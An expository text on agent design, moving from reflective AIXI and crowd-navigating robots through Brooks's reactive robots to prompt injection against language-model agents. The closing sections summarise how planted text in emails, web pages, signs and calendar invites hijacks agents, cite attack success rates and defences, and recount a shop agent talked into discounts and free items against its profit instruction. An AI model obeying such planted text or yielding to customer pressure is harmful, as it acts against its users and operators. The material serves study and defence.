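### Agents among their own hypotheses

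A more ambitious repair enlarges the set of hypotheses to include worlds that contain the agent. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, did this with a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program consults the device. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. If AIXI and its possible environments can all consult the oracle, they are equally hard to compute, and this reflective AIXI can consider a world that contains agents like itself.

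Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because an ordinary program that uses random numbers can approximate reflective AIXI more closely the longer it runs. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it's unclear how it would judge a chance to improve itself.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts what it will probably do later, the same way it predicts everything else, and then chooses the best next action given that prediction, rather than planning its whole future. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and two colleagues, compares this with human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following. Self-AIXI needs a set of possible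 policies that includes an optimal one, and the paper shows that reflective oracles provide such a set.

In November 2025, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues extended self-prediction to worlds with several agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents hold hypotheses about entire "universes", each of which includes the agent and the way it learns. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on the truth. This condition is hard to meet with more than one agent, because the first needs a correct hypothesis about the second, whose behaviour depends on its hypotheses about the first. Adding the missing hypothesis to one agent changes its behaviour, which makes the other's hypotheses wrong again. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor exists that avoids this circular problem. They call it the Reflective Universal Inductor and offer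 it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

An agent may act differently if its model of the world includes itself. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of the same program must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A planner that treats its choice as separate from the rest of the world defects. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues take their own cooperation as evidence that the twin will cooperate, so they cooperate. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether cooperating for this reason is rational.

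Reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and the universal version of Meulemans and colleagues' framework are idealisations, and none solves Emmy's problem of being smaller than her world. An engineer who wants to keep a robot away from the stairs can forbid stairs, but that protects the robot only from the dangers the engineer has thought of.

### The freezing robot problem

Planners can also leave out the robot's effect on people, and this omission stops real robots. Suppose the coffee robot enters a corridor and three people walk towards it side by side. It predicts that they will stay side by side, finds no gap, and stops or backs away, even though the people would have made room for it, as they do for each other.

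Trautman and Krause (2010) described the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless evasive movements. Driverless cars can stall in traffic in a similar way.

Uncertainty is part of the cause. A robot can predict where a person will be in one second more accurately than where she will be in five, so the area it has to avoid grows the further ahead it looks. In a crowd, these areas soon cover the floor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports an argument that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem, because a robot that expects no cooperation will still choose a drastic detour over a small adjustment. In the corridor, the robot could predict perfectly how the three people would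 walk if it were not there and still find the way blocked.

Trautman and Krause's solution was to predict the robot and the people together:

p(all paths) ∝ ψ × p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × … × p(person n's path)

The factor ψ is close to 1 if everybody stays well apart and drops sharply if any two paths come close at the same moment. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path, observes again and repeats.

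An example with invented numbers shows how the joint model lets the robot move. A person is walking straight at the robot. Considered on her own, she has a 0.9 probability of continuing and a 0.1 probability of stepping aside. A planner that ignores its own presence calculates a 90% chance of collision and rejects the path. In the joint model, suppose the robot moves forward with a probability of 0.8 and waits with a probability of 0.2, and ψ is 0.01 for a collision and 1 otherwise. If she continues, she hits the robot whether it moves or waits, so the scores are 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0072 with the robot moving and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0018 with it waiting. If she steps aside, the scores are 0.08 with the robot moving and 0.02 with it waiting. The combination with the highest score is therefore the one in which she steps aside and the robot moves forward.

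### Tests in crowds

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The team completed 488 runs over about three months. In each run, a robot tried to cross six metres of floor among the customers. An operator walked nearby and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was acting to avoid a collision. These stops counted as unsafe, as did collisions with walls.

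Of the three main planners, the noncooperative one predicted each person separately. The other two were joint planners, one that assumed a single known destination per person and one that allowed for several possible destinations. The three did not face equally dense crowds, so the last column of the table applies each planner's failure rate at each density to the mix of crowds that the noncooperative planner faced.

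| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, same mix of crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint, one destination | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint, several destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman and colleagues report that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the best joint planner. With the correction, it was unsafe about twice as often, which is still a large difference, though some of the densest groups contain only two or three runs. The simpler joint planner also beat the noncooperative one, even though it used a cruder model to predict where individuals were going. This supports the claim that cooperation matters more than better prediction of each person. Above about 0.8 people per square metre, when customers stood almost shoulder to shoulder, all three planners failed consistently.

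The noncooperative robot often kept moving instead of freezing, but its excessive caution made it less safe. Trautman and colleagues explain that this planner "believes itself invisible", so it found no safe way through the crowd and crept along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid hitting them.

They also tested a reactive planner, which drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed that was safe for the next half second. It was always safe, but in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin out. Trautman and colleagues suggest that people can't tell whether a motionless robot is switched off or waiting for them. The joint planner kept turning the robot on the spot to look for a way through. One customer moved round with it, always staying in front, which the team called the "robot dance".

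Joint prediction works only if people notice the robot. Customers in a crowd could hardly see the first version, a low base with a laptop and a camera. The team built it up to about the shape of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face, and people responded well. A robot that relies on people to make way could be dangerous to someone looking at a phone.

More recent systems try to estimate how much cooperation to expect. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) describes a robot that infers how cooperative nearby pedestrians are and adjusts how far ahead it plans. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports 20 trials without collisions or freezing in a science museum on a busy holiday, often with about ten people to navigate around. However, the robot moved only while a supervisor held its handle, and visitors may have been making way for the supervisor.

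Robots can still be too cautious even in small groups. In October 2026, *CoopUQ* reported 48 trials in four everyday settings, with one to three pedestrians who had no instructions to avoid the robots. Robots ran out of time mainly because they slowed down or went back and forth among the furniture while people kept walking nearby. Robots surrounded by people sometimes hit a wall, as the noncooperative robot in the cafeteria did. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report tests at controlled densities, so it is hard to tell how much the field has improved since 2013.

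## How reactive robots work and why they get trapped

In the cafeteria trials, only the reactive planner, which looked half a second ahead, was always safe. From the mid-1980s, Brooks and his group at MIT built whole robots that looked ahead even less. Brooks argued that a robot doesn't need a central model of the world if it senses the world often enough, and his robots' success at simple tasks supported this view.

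### The case against a central model

Brooks doubted that any single description of the world could suit every task a robot might face, as a central model must. In a classic planning puzzle, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and the program describes the world in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what. That description doesn't help a robot decide whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks instead proposed that each part of the robot read only the sensors it needs and act on the readings immediately.

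He also appealed to evolution. By his figures, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects 450 million years ago, but humans in roughly their present form only 2.5 million years ago, and farming 19,000 years ago. Brooks concluded that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once an animal can do both. He rejected the alternative reading, that symbols were the decisive invention because progress sped up so much after they appeared, on the grounds that robots that reasoned with symbols performed worse than his own. The history of computing also gives him some support, since a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot could reliably clear a table.

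### Subsumption, layer by layer

Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture. Its building blocks are finite state machines, each with a handful of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. Brooks added timers and a few registers that hold the latest messages. A machine for avoiding obstacles might wait for a sonar reading, compute a direction, send it to the motors and wait again. In the original version, the machines share no memory and communicate only by sending small messages along wires.

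The builders group these machines into layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces its own behaviour. They get one layer working, then add the next without changing it. A new layer can override an old one by inhibiting a machine's output, which briefly blocks its messages, or by suppressing a machine's input, which briefly replaces the usual messages with the new layer's. On most of the MIT robots the clock ticked every 0.04 seconds, and either effect lasted two ticks. A higher layer therefore has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stops, the layer below takes over again within a tenth of a second.

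Allen, the group's first robot, had three layers. The first kept it away from obstacles. Each sonar echo counted as a push away from the object that reflected it. The push weakened with the square of the distance, and the robot moved in the direction of the summed pushes. A separate reflex halted it if something was right in front. With this layer alone, Allen stood in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then moved away. The second layer picked a random direction about every ten seconds and added it to the pushes, so the robot wandered while avoiding obstacles. The third used the sonar to find distant places and steered towards them, which suppressed the random direction. Because the pushes could still deflect the robot, this layer measured how far it had travelled and corrected the heading.

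Later robots did more with the same method. Herbert wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from desks. The program that found a can lined the robot up in front of it, and the arm began to search when its own program detected that the wheels had stopped, without any message from the first program. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would continue as if it had found the can itself. A planner with fixed expectations might have treated this as an error.

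Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing a kilogram, walked over rough ground without any central record of where its legs were. Its successive layers let it stand, walk without sensing anything, adjust to the force on each leg, lift its feet over obstacles, and follow people by their body heat. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars, wandered and chased moving objects using a program that fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates. Brooks describes demonstrations but doesn't give success rates, so it's hard to say how often the robots failed. But they coped with real rooms and cluttered desks using very little computing power.

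### Stuck in a dead end

A robot that sums pushes and pulls, as Allen did, gets trapped in dead ends. Suppose a robot feels a constant pull of strength 1 towards its charger, and each wall pushes it away with a strength of 0.25/d², where d is the distance to that wall in metres. The charger is straight ahead, behind a U-shaped alcove that is four metres deep, two metres wide and open towards the robot.

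The robot drives in along the middle. The side walls are each one metre away, so their pushes cancel. The back wall's push is only 0.06 at two metres and 0.25 at one metre, so the robot keeps going. At half a metre the push reaches 1, which equals the pull, and the robot stops. If it rolls on to 0.4 metres, the push rises to 1.56 and drives it back. If it backs off to 0.6 metres, the push falls to 0.69 and the pull brings it in again. If it drifts 20 centimetres to one side, the nearer side wall pushes with 0.39 and the further one with 0.17, so it returns to the middle. It will stay there until its battery runs out, even though its sensors all work and its rules operate as designed.

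A thin post would not trap the same robot. The forces also balance half a metre in front of a post, but if the robot drifts slightly to one side, the post pushes it further that way and it slides past. Designers who tested the robot only among chair legs could easily conclude that the method works.

Random movement doesn't help much. If the robot moves at 0.3 metres per second and changes direction every ten seconds, as Allen did when wandering, one random move takes it at most three metres, and the mouth of the alcove is 3.5 metres away. Several lucky moves in a row might take it outside, but the pull would bring it straight back in unless it had also passed the end of a side wall. Allen's goal-seeking layer also suppressed the random direction.

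To leave the alcove, the robot has to move away from its goal for a while. A robot with no memory and no randomness does the same thing whenever it gets the same readings, so it cannot try the direct route first and then give up on it. Following the wall works better, because a robot that keeps the wall on its right goes in along one side of the alcove and comes out along the other. It also needs a rule for when to stop, or it may circle the alcove forever. For this it only has to store one number, its distance from the goal when it met the wall. Once it is closer than that, with clear floor ahead, it can leave the wall and head for the charger.

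### Behaviours that undo each other's work

Two opposed behaviours can combine to produce a useful one. *Behavior-Based Artificial Intelligence* (Maes, 1993) describes a robot by Maja Mataric that follows walls, although none of its modules has that job. One module steers towards the wall when the robot is too far away, and another steers away when it is too close. How much such a robot weaves depends on its speed and how long it takes to respond. Suppose both modules switch at 50 centimetres, and the robot drifts sideways at 20 centimetres per second and takes half a second to respond. It would swing between 40 and 60 centimetres from the wall. With a delay of one 0.04-second tick, it would stray less than a centimetre either way.

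Oscillating between tasks does harm when switching takes a lot of time or effort. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, describes a simple way for reactive robots to choose among several needs: each need builds up like the charge in a capacitor, and the robot acts on the strongest. For example, a robot could water two plants at opposite ends of a corridor by always going to the drier one. After one splash, the first plant would be slightly less dry than the second, so the robot would drive to the other end, splash that plant, and drive back. If each plant needed ten one-second splashes and each drive took a minute, the job would take over 19 minutes. Finishing one plant before starting the other would take 80 seconds.

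Fixed priorities between layers prevent this kind of dithering as long as the higher layer keeps sending messages. If it sent one only every four ticks, it would have control for two ticks and lose it for the next two, and the robot would switch back and forth about six times a second.

An agent can also alternate for ever when each decision comes from a correct plan. Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, give a small formal example, which amounts to a robot that has to press a button in a room with a lamp. The lamp is irrelevant, but the robot's planner doesn't look for the shortest plan. If the lamp is on, the planner proposes switching it off and then pressing the button; if the lamp is off, it proposes switching it on first. Either plan would work if the robot completed it, but if the robot replans after the first step, it will switch the lamp on and off for ever.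 Replanning at every step helps when the robot's model is stale, but here it stops the robot from reaching its goal. The problem disappears if the planner always finds a shortest plan, because then every step leaves one fewer to go.

### Universal plans

Brooks's group had to work out by hand how a robot should react. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* that a planning program could work out the reactions in advance. He gives the program a goal but no starting point, so it has to specify a suitable reaction for every situation it anticipates. The robot then looks up its reactions in this "universal plan" as it goes. In one of Schoppers's examples, a baby sometimes knocks over or moves a set of toy blocks. An ordinary plan fails when the baby interferes, but a universal plan already contains a reaction to the new arrangement.

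Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected in 1989 that the table of reactions would be far too large. If a robot has n yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings can occur, there are 2^n situations. Ten sensors give 1,024 and thirty give 1,073,741,824. A clever circuit might store the table more compactly than entry by entry, so Ginsberg counted circuits as well. If the robot has a different actions and the plan can switch each of them on or off, the number of possible plans is

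(2^a)^(2^n)

but the number of different circuits with g logic gates is at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

The 16 is the number of possible types of two-input gate, and the other factor is the number of ways to wire the gates together. For the simplest decision, whether to act at all (a = 1), thirty sensors allow 2 to the power of 1.07 billion plans. Circuits with ten million gates can express at most 2 to the power of about 0.51 billion of them, a vanishingly small share. Ginsberg concluded that the number of gates generally has to grow exponentially with the number of sensors. An approximate plan that gets the action slightly wrong doesn't generally help, because just deciding whether to act already takes this many gates.

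He also used Schoppers's baby example to argue against him. If the baby moves the first block while the robot is fetching the second, the robot goes back to the first, and then the baby moves it again. A person would soon try something new. Depending on many details, including whose baby it is, the best choice might be to carry both blocks at once or to lock the baby in the bathroom.

Ginsberg thought stored reactions were reasonable for walking or playing a video game, and he did not deny that designers can prepare for every reasonably likely event. But he argued that beyond those events the agent must either plan afresh or remain limited by what its designers foresaw. Nils Nilsson had suggested making "plan" one of the stored actions, which leads towards a hybrid architecture. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) treats the difference between complete reactive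 plans and partial stores of earlier planning as agreed.

### How far the table can shrink

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the counting argument would also rule out vision, because an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The argument applies to arbitrary functions, but real images and real tasks have structure.

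Ginsberg had chosen stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" as a hard problem for universal plans. Chapman's program, Blockhead, solved a more general version, copying a stack in a world of 45 blocks. These blocks have about 10^56 possible arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a decision circuit of only 152 gates. It keeps markers on its view of the scene, with one on the block it has to copy next, one on a block with the same letter, and one on the top of the pile containing that second block. If the last two markers coincide, the second block is free and Blockhead adds it to the copy. Otherwise it puts the top block on the table and checks again. It doesn't matter what the other blocks in the pile are, so Blockhead needs no separate rule for each arrangement.

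Blockhead differs somewhat from the table that Ginsberg attacked, however, because the positions of its markers are a form of memory and it relies heavily on its visual system. In the demonstration, that system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of recognising the blocks in an image. Ginsberg had already complained that Nilsson's solution to the fruitcake problem relied on purpose-built sensors that reported how much of the word was complete. Chapman's markers are more general, but someone still has to build a visual system that can place them correctly in a real room.

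*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) also defends compression. It presents a universal plan as a way of using more memory to save time, with each stored reaction covering a whole class of situations. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, estimates the saving. Ginsberg had assumed that sensor readings are independent, but many combinations can't occur, since a block can't be both on the table and on another block. Rules can also contain variables, so "If something is on top of the block you need, move it" covers every block, whereas a plain table would need separate entries. With N blocks, the number of situations grows roughly as N^N, but Schoppers's plans grow only as N³. For ten blocks, these expressions equal ten billion and one thousand, although actual plan size also depends on constant factors.

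Jonsson and Backstrom proved that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no method of compression can work for every planning problem. Some problems would then have no universal plan that is small, quick to consult and certain to reach the goal whenever it is reachable. Using variables, as Schoppers did, does not remove this limit. The other requirements are easy to meet if the plan can be large or slow. A huge table can give an answer quickly, and a small planning program can give the same answer after what may be a very long search.

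These proofs concern the worst case, so they don't rule out compact plans for the blocks world. But an earlier result by Bart Selman, which Jonsson and Backstrom discuss, makes it very unlikely that a compact plan can always find the shortest solution there. A plan may therefore need a billion entries for a task with little structure, but most tasks people give to robots need far fewer.

### Which tasks need look-ahead

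Compression cannot help if the sensors don't supply the necessary information in the first place. Kirsh accepted that perception alone can control a startling amount of intelligent behaviour, and used the jigsaw puzzle as an example. A player can see or feel whether a piece fits, and placing a piece correctly never spoils a later move. Reactive control works for tasks like this, where local cues are enough to choose a good next step and such steps don't lead into traps. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that often fall short:

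- Dealing with other agents often requires predictions of what they will do, including how they will interpret one's own actions.
- Taking precautions means responding to events that the sensors cannot yet detect.
- Following a recipe or taking advice means applying a general description to what one sees from one's own position.
- Solving a problem, such as making room for a pot in a full refrigerator, means considering arrangements before trying them.
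- Talking, playing music and other creative activities depend on much more than the current surroundings.

Making tea involves several of these. Pouring and stirring need little more than perception. But the number of cups depends on guests who may be in another room, and how to load the tray well depends on what still has to go on it and on the route to the parlour.

Kirsh argued that such tasks require concepts, by which he meant the ability to recognise features that different things share and to recombine those features in thought. An agent with the concept "red" can think about a red apple it has never seen. Concepts also change what the agent expects. If you hear that a friend has broken his legs, you will look out for someone on crutches and may recognise him from a distance, even though nothing you could see when you heard the news suggested crutches.

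The same argument applies to the alcove. Kirsh points out that reactive robots depend on a benign world, in which a wrong move seldom traps the robot. After most wrong moves, it can carry on from its new position or retrace its steps. But to retrace its steps, it must remember the way and recognise places from the opposite side. Animals can often do this by scent, whereas a robot with a camera needs a record of the scene that doesn't depend on its viewpoint.

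### Maps and goals without a planner

Mataric's robot Toto, which Brooks describes, is the best evidence that reactive robots can deal with things beyond the reach of their sensors. Its lower-level behaviours keep it moving along walls and corridors without collisions, while others detect landmarks. When Toto finds a new landmark, an unused behaviour assigns itself to that place and forms links with the behaviours for adjacent places. If someone presses a button to send Toto somewhere, a signal spreads from the destination along these links and guides the robot from place to place, without any part of the program storing the whole route.

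This kind of map should get a robot out of the alcove once it has explored the area, because the back of the alcove links only to its opening, so the signal from the charger can arrive only from that direction. However, Toto still relies on a world model, though not a central one. Like any map, it can become outdated, for example if someone closes a door. Mataric later made Toto predict which landmark should come next, so that it could recover after getting lost, and roughly estimate its position using its compass. Toto therefore shows that a robot can have a map without a central planner, but it is poor evidence that a robot can do without a map.

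Maes gave a similar answer about goals in work that included the 1990 paper *Situated Agents Can Have Goals*. In her networks, modules activate and inhibit one another, and this competition determines what the agent does. The agent behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, although nothing inside it corresponds to a plan. Maes acknowledged that researchers did not yet know how to design local rules that produce a desired overall behaviour, or when that behaviour is stable. She also thought neither camp had had much success with the problems the other studied.

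Brooks was less conciliatory, and used the word "puzzlitis" for the habit of testing systems on the most obscure cases. He argued that designing a robot to solve unlikely puzzles makes it more complicated and so less robust. This is a reasonable defence against some of Ginsberg's examples, but not against dead ends, which are common in ordinary buildings.

### The wasp that may not repeat itself

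Cognitive scientists have often illustrated rigid behaviour with a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, inspects the burrow, and then drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported this in 1879, after moving one wasp's cricket about forty times with the same result. Douglas Hofstadter and Dennett later made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent until someone disrupts it.

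In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer reviewed the evidence and found it much weaker than the retellings suggest. Fabre himself had found another colony where the wasps stopped inspecting after two or three repetitions and pulled the cricket straight in. Later studies, up to the last one in 1985, also had mixed results, so endless repetition is not the wasps' standard response.

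A robot could easily have the fault that the story attributes to the wasp. A robot with the rules "if the cricket is away from the entrance, fetch it" and "if the cricket has just reached the entrance, inspect the burrow" would repeat the cycle every time the experimenter moved the cricket. Storing the single fact that it had already inspected the burrow would end the loop. But a second inspection isn't obviously foolish, because whatever moved the cricket might now be in the burrow.

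### Reactive policies that learn

Engineers today often train a neural network to control a robot instead of writing its rules by hand. The network learns to turn camera images into movements, either from recorded demonstrations or by trial and error. If it receives only the current image, it is a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense, and training compresses the table.

The network extends what it learned from its examples to similar situations, rather than storing a reaction for every situation. With thirty yes-or-no conditions, a million different examples would cover less than 0.1% of the combinations. The network may handle most of the rest correctly if the task has enough structure, but it can fail badly when a new situation differs from the training data in an important way. Someone who reads a set of written rules can see a gap in them, but a network normally produces some movement in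 every situation, so a gap may not show until the robot does something wrong.

One mistake can also lead to others. Suppose a network learned from a person who always steered down the middle of a corridor, and each second it has a 1% chance of drifting into a position the person was never in. The chance that it hasn't drifted after 100 seconds is about 37%. Once it drifts, it has no examples of how to recover. Developers can reduce this risk by including recoveries in the training data.

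Training does not by itself stop a robot from getting stuck in dead ends or oscillating, because a network that receives only current input has no more memory than a robot with written rules. Many networks therefore also receive recent images or choose several movements at once, which can reduce dithering. But if the network's memory covers two seconds and leaving the alcove takes twelve, the robot can still turn back because the network no longer has any record of the dead end.

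Robots have changed more in their ability to take advice. Those that run on language models can take instructions in ordinary words, which Kirsh thought would be very hard for machines like Brooks's. They do this using a large store of learned knowledge about objects and what people do with them, which is closer to the concepts Kirsh asked for than to the wires that connected Allen's sonar to its motors.

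## How surroundings can take over an agent's behaviour

A robot that takes advice in ordinary language may take it from the wrong person. Brooks's robots had a simpler form of this weakness. Genghis, for example, followed people by their body heat, so anyone who walked in front of it could lead it astray. A reactive agent acts on what it senses, so anyone who controls some of its sensory input partly controls its behaviour.

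The possible damage depends on what the agent can do. Someone who holds a lighter under a thermostat can turn the heating off, but cannot make the thermostat do anything else. An agent that reads email, browses the web and pays bills gives an attacker far more actions to misuse, and strangers can write to many of the places it reads.

### Instructions and data in the same text

At each step, a language-model agent typically receives one long text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of its earlier actions. The model then writes its next action. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that such a model works directly on text and has no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. If a web page contains a sentence worded as a request, the model may carry it out as if the user had written it.

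In indirect prompt injection, an agent wrongly treats text or images in its surroundings as instructions. An attacker can cause this without contacting the agent, by leaving the text where the agent will read it. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs data as commands. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model receives both in the same input. Developers can train the model to prioritise the user's request, which makes mistakes rarer but does not rule them out.

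An agent can't ignore every instruction it comes across, either. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, give the example of a checkout page with an instruction to log in first. An agent that ignored this would never complete the purchase. It has to judge where each instruction comes from, because a sentence that can be trusted in a shop's own menu can be suspicious in a customer review.

### Misleading signs and images

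Attackers can make a neural network misidentify what an image shows by making small changes that a person might not notice. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an open problem after more than a decade of research. Many defences looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that broke thirteen defences, all of which had already passed tests with adaptive attacks.

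A misleading sign can misdirect a system even if the system reads it perfectly. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed deceptive instructions in the view of systems that combine vision and language. They tested the attack in simulated and physical tasks, including emergency drone landing, autonomous driving and aerial object tracking, and on a real robotic vehicle. The attack exploits the ability to understand language and images, so better perception alone will not stop it. A robot that cannot read would be immune to written instructions, including useful ones such as a wet-floor warning.

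*AgentDojo* and similar tests concern software, but the same confusion can arise when a robot reads text in its surroundings. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes an attacker who puts text on a printed notice, a label or a wall sign. The robot's perception system then adds that text to the observations that the language model receives. In the experiments, the researchers inserted the text directly into those observations. They call their success rates an upper bound because a real camera would misread some signs. Real success rates will move closer to that bound as text recognition improves.

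### How often attacks succeed

*AgentDojo* gives an agent 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office with email and a calendar, a workplace chat service, a travel agency and a bank. Debenedetti and colleagues combined these tasks with attackers' goals to produce 629 security cases. A program then checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted. The researchers avoided using another language model as the judge, because an injection might fool it too.

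Debenedetti and colleagues' general-purpose attack on GPT-4o succeeded in up to 47.7% of cases. The rate was 92% in the chat setting, and they suggest this is because attackers there control a large share of what the agent's tools return. This fits the idea that influence over an agent's input brings influence over its behaviour. An attack that required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email personal information never succeeded, though the agent often did one of the two.

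More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that a model resists attacks or that it is not competent enough to carry out the attacker's task. In *AgentDyn*, for example, attacks succeeded about 11.9% of the time against both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, but without an attack Claude completed 60% of its tasks and Llama only 10%.

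The other two undefended models in that comparison did worse, with attack rates of 37.8% for GPT-4o and 20.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the four is a frontier model as of late 2026. Li and colleagues deliberately focused on older models because developers have probably trained newer ones, such as the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, on the standard attack wording. They also concede that their attacks are relatively weak against the latest models. A newer model could score very well on a fixed test and still be vulnerable to an attacker who tries something different.

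Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using attacks that adapt to the agent and its defence. A filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o mini, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Some defences that restrict what an agent may do worked much better. Ma and colleagues also cite work in which attacks on many published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time when other researchers had access to the models' weights and full knowledge of the defences. Few real attackers have such access, so this figure is a worst case.

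Even a low attack success rate can be dangerous if an agent reads a lot of hostile text, because small risks add up, as they did for the robot with a 1% chance per second of drifting off course. But a model tends to respond similarly to similar texts, so if an attacker sends a hundred copies of one text, they might all fail or most might work.

The user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues distinguish requests that specify the action and all its details ("pay Anna 50 euros"), requests that leave details for the agent to look up ("pay the bill in this file"), and requests that leave the action itself open ("deal with the email from my landlord"). Attacks succeeded much more often when the action was open. In the landlord example, the user has asked the agent to act on whatever the email says, and the agent has little basis for distinguishing the landlord's wishes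 from an attacker's.

### A shopkeeper that customers could talk round

An agent can also lose control of its behaviour through ordinary conversation. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a language-model agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and used the company's chat service to talk to customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its instructions in *Project Vend*. They told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

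Claudius ran the shop at a loss. Customers persuaded it to issue many discount codes and to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

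These customers were supposed to write to the shopkeeper, and it was supposed to take their wishes into account, so they were not injecting instructions in the usual sense. But the latest message often affected its behaviour more than its standing instruction to make a profit. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree.

Persuasion doesn't explain all the losses. The shop's value fell most steeply after Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and offered them at a loss because it quoted prices without doing any research. It also failed to accept $100 for six cans of a soft drink that it could have bought for $15, although an agent that merely did whatever customers wanted would have made the sale.

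Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company switched the agent, Claudius, to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The company also gave it better research tools, records of customers and orders, and a constant view of what each item had cost. Claudius could now collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Both agents used the same model, so Cash shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite Cash's decisions.

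Anthropic gives more credit to a simple procedure that required Claudius to check the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. In effect, the procedure made it deliberate a little before responding. The procedure's effect is hard to separate from that of the newer models and tools, and Anthropic notes that its employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals.

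Some employees tried other tricks. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. During a vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius believed an employee who claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. Anthropic had to step in to restore Cash as chief executive.

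### Fixing the plan before reading

If outside text can change what an agent does next, one defence is to decide what the agent will do before it reads any of that text. The same detachment from the surroundings that makes a coffee robot dangerous then helps protect the agent.

Debenedetti and colleagues tried a simple version of this in *AgentDojo*. Before reading any outside data, the model chose the tools it would need and lost access to the rest. An agent that only had to summarise emails could read them but not send any. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. The restriction can't help when the tools for the task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the cases.

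Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter design called plan-then-execute. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. Suppose the calendar includes a stranger's invitation that contains an instruction to forward the user's private emails. An ordinary agent chooses its next action after reading that instruction, so it may forward the emails.

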